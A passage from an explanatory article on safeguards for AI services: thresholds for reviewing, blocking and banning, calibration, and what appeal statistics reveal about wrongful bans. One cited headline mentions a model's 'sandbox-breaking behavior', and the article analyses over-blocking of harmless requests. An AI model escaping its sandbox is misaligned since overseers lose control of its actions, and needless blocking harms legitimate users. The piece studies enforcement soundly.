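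Mishra and colleagues deliberately favor systems that use account information to interpret a comment over systems that label the person abusive. They worry that a platform might, for example, use someone's past abuse as a reason to bar them from a conversation meant to repair the harm. Using account information only to interpret requests is a good default, but it needs exceptions. If someone gathers the parts of an attack over several requests, there may be no single request that justifies a refusal, and the only effective response is to act on the account.

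### Different thresholds for review, blocking and banning

A wrongful ban does far more damage than an unnecessary review, so one threshold can't suit both. If acting on a harmful case brings a benefit $b$ and acting on a harmless one has a cost $c$, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The costs in this table are invented, and each is relative to the benefit of that action in a harmful case.

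| Action | Cost if the case is harmless | Threshold | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1/19 of the benefit | 5% | The request or the account |
| Blocking a reply | Equal to the benefit | 50% | The request |
| Banning the account | 19 times the benefit | 95% | The account |

The threshold for blocking a request should depend on the severity of the harm. If helping with a biological weapon is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless question, blocking is justified when the probability that the request is for a weapon reaches 1%. Such thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. An account score that counts the same false flag several times could put the estimated probability that an innocent customer is malicious above 95%.

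It's sensible to require something besides the score for a ban, such as a person confirming at least one violation from the content itself. The account score could then trigger a review, but not a ban without that confirmation. Anthropic also acts on replies and accounts separately, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't give the thresholds.

Moving a threshold can greatly change customers' experience. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Both can be true if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes. If only 8.3% of them were correct, as in the first worked example, and the new model dropped only mistaken ones, precision would rise to 18% with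 no loss of recall. But the drop could also include missed attacks, so an operator that makes such a change should measure recall again.

Even correct bans cost the operator money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). An operator that includes this revenue in the formula's cost term, $c$, will set its ban threshold too high. That term should cover only harm to innocent people, and the staff who set the threshold should not have sales targets.

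### What appeals can and can't measure

Appeals are the main public evidence of wrongful bans. From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). So 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850.

Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts it has, and the number of harmless accounts it banned is unknown. The figures don't give the precision of its bans either, for several reasons:

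- Most people who lose an account don't appeal. If the 1,700 were the only mistakes, 0.12% of bans were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 47,000 mistakes, or 3.3%. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal than abusers, which would put the share below 3.3%, but many may simply open another account or switch to a competitor.
- Reviewers make mistakes too. They may uphold a wrongful ban because the file is full of false flags, or restore a guilty customer who tells a good story.
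- Not every ban comes from a classifier of harmful content. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists breaches of its terms and accounts created in unsupported locations.
- An appeal decided in July may concern a ban from June, so the overturned bans don't all belong to the 1.45 million.

Comparisons between periods have the same problems. Anthropic's published figures show similar success rates for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025, but the rate more than tripled in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year.

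| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The jump might mean that faster enforcement caught more innocent people. It might also reflect more lenient reviewers or a different mix of bans. An operator should investigate a change like this, starting with which rule or classifier led to the overturned bans.

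Reviewing a random sample of bans would give a much better estimate of how many are wrong. If experts re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans without seeing the account score and found that 3% were wrong, the 95% interval would be roughly 2% to 4%. The false-positive rate would then be the estimated number of wrongful bans divided by the number of harmless accounts, which could be estimated from a separate audit of accounts still in use.
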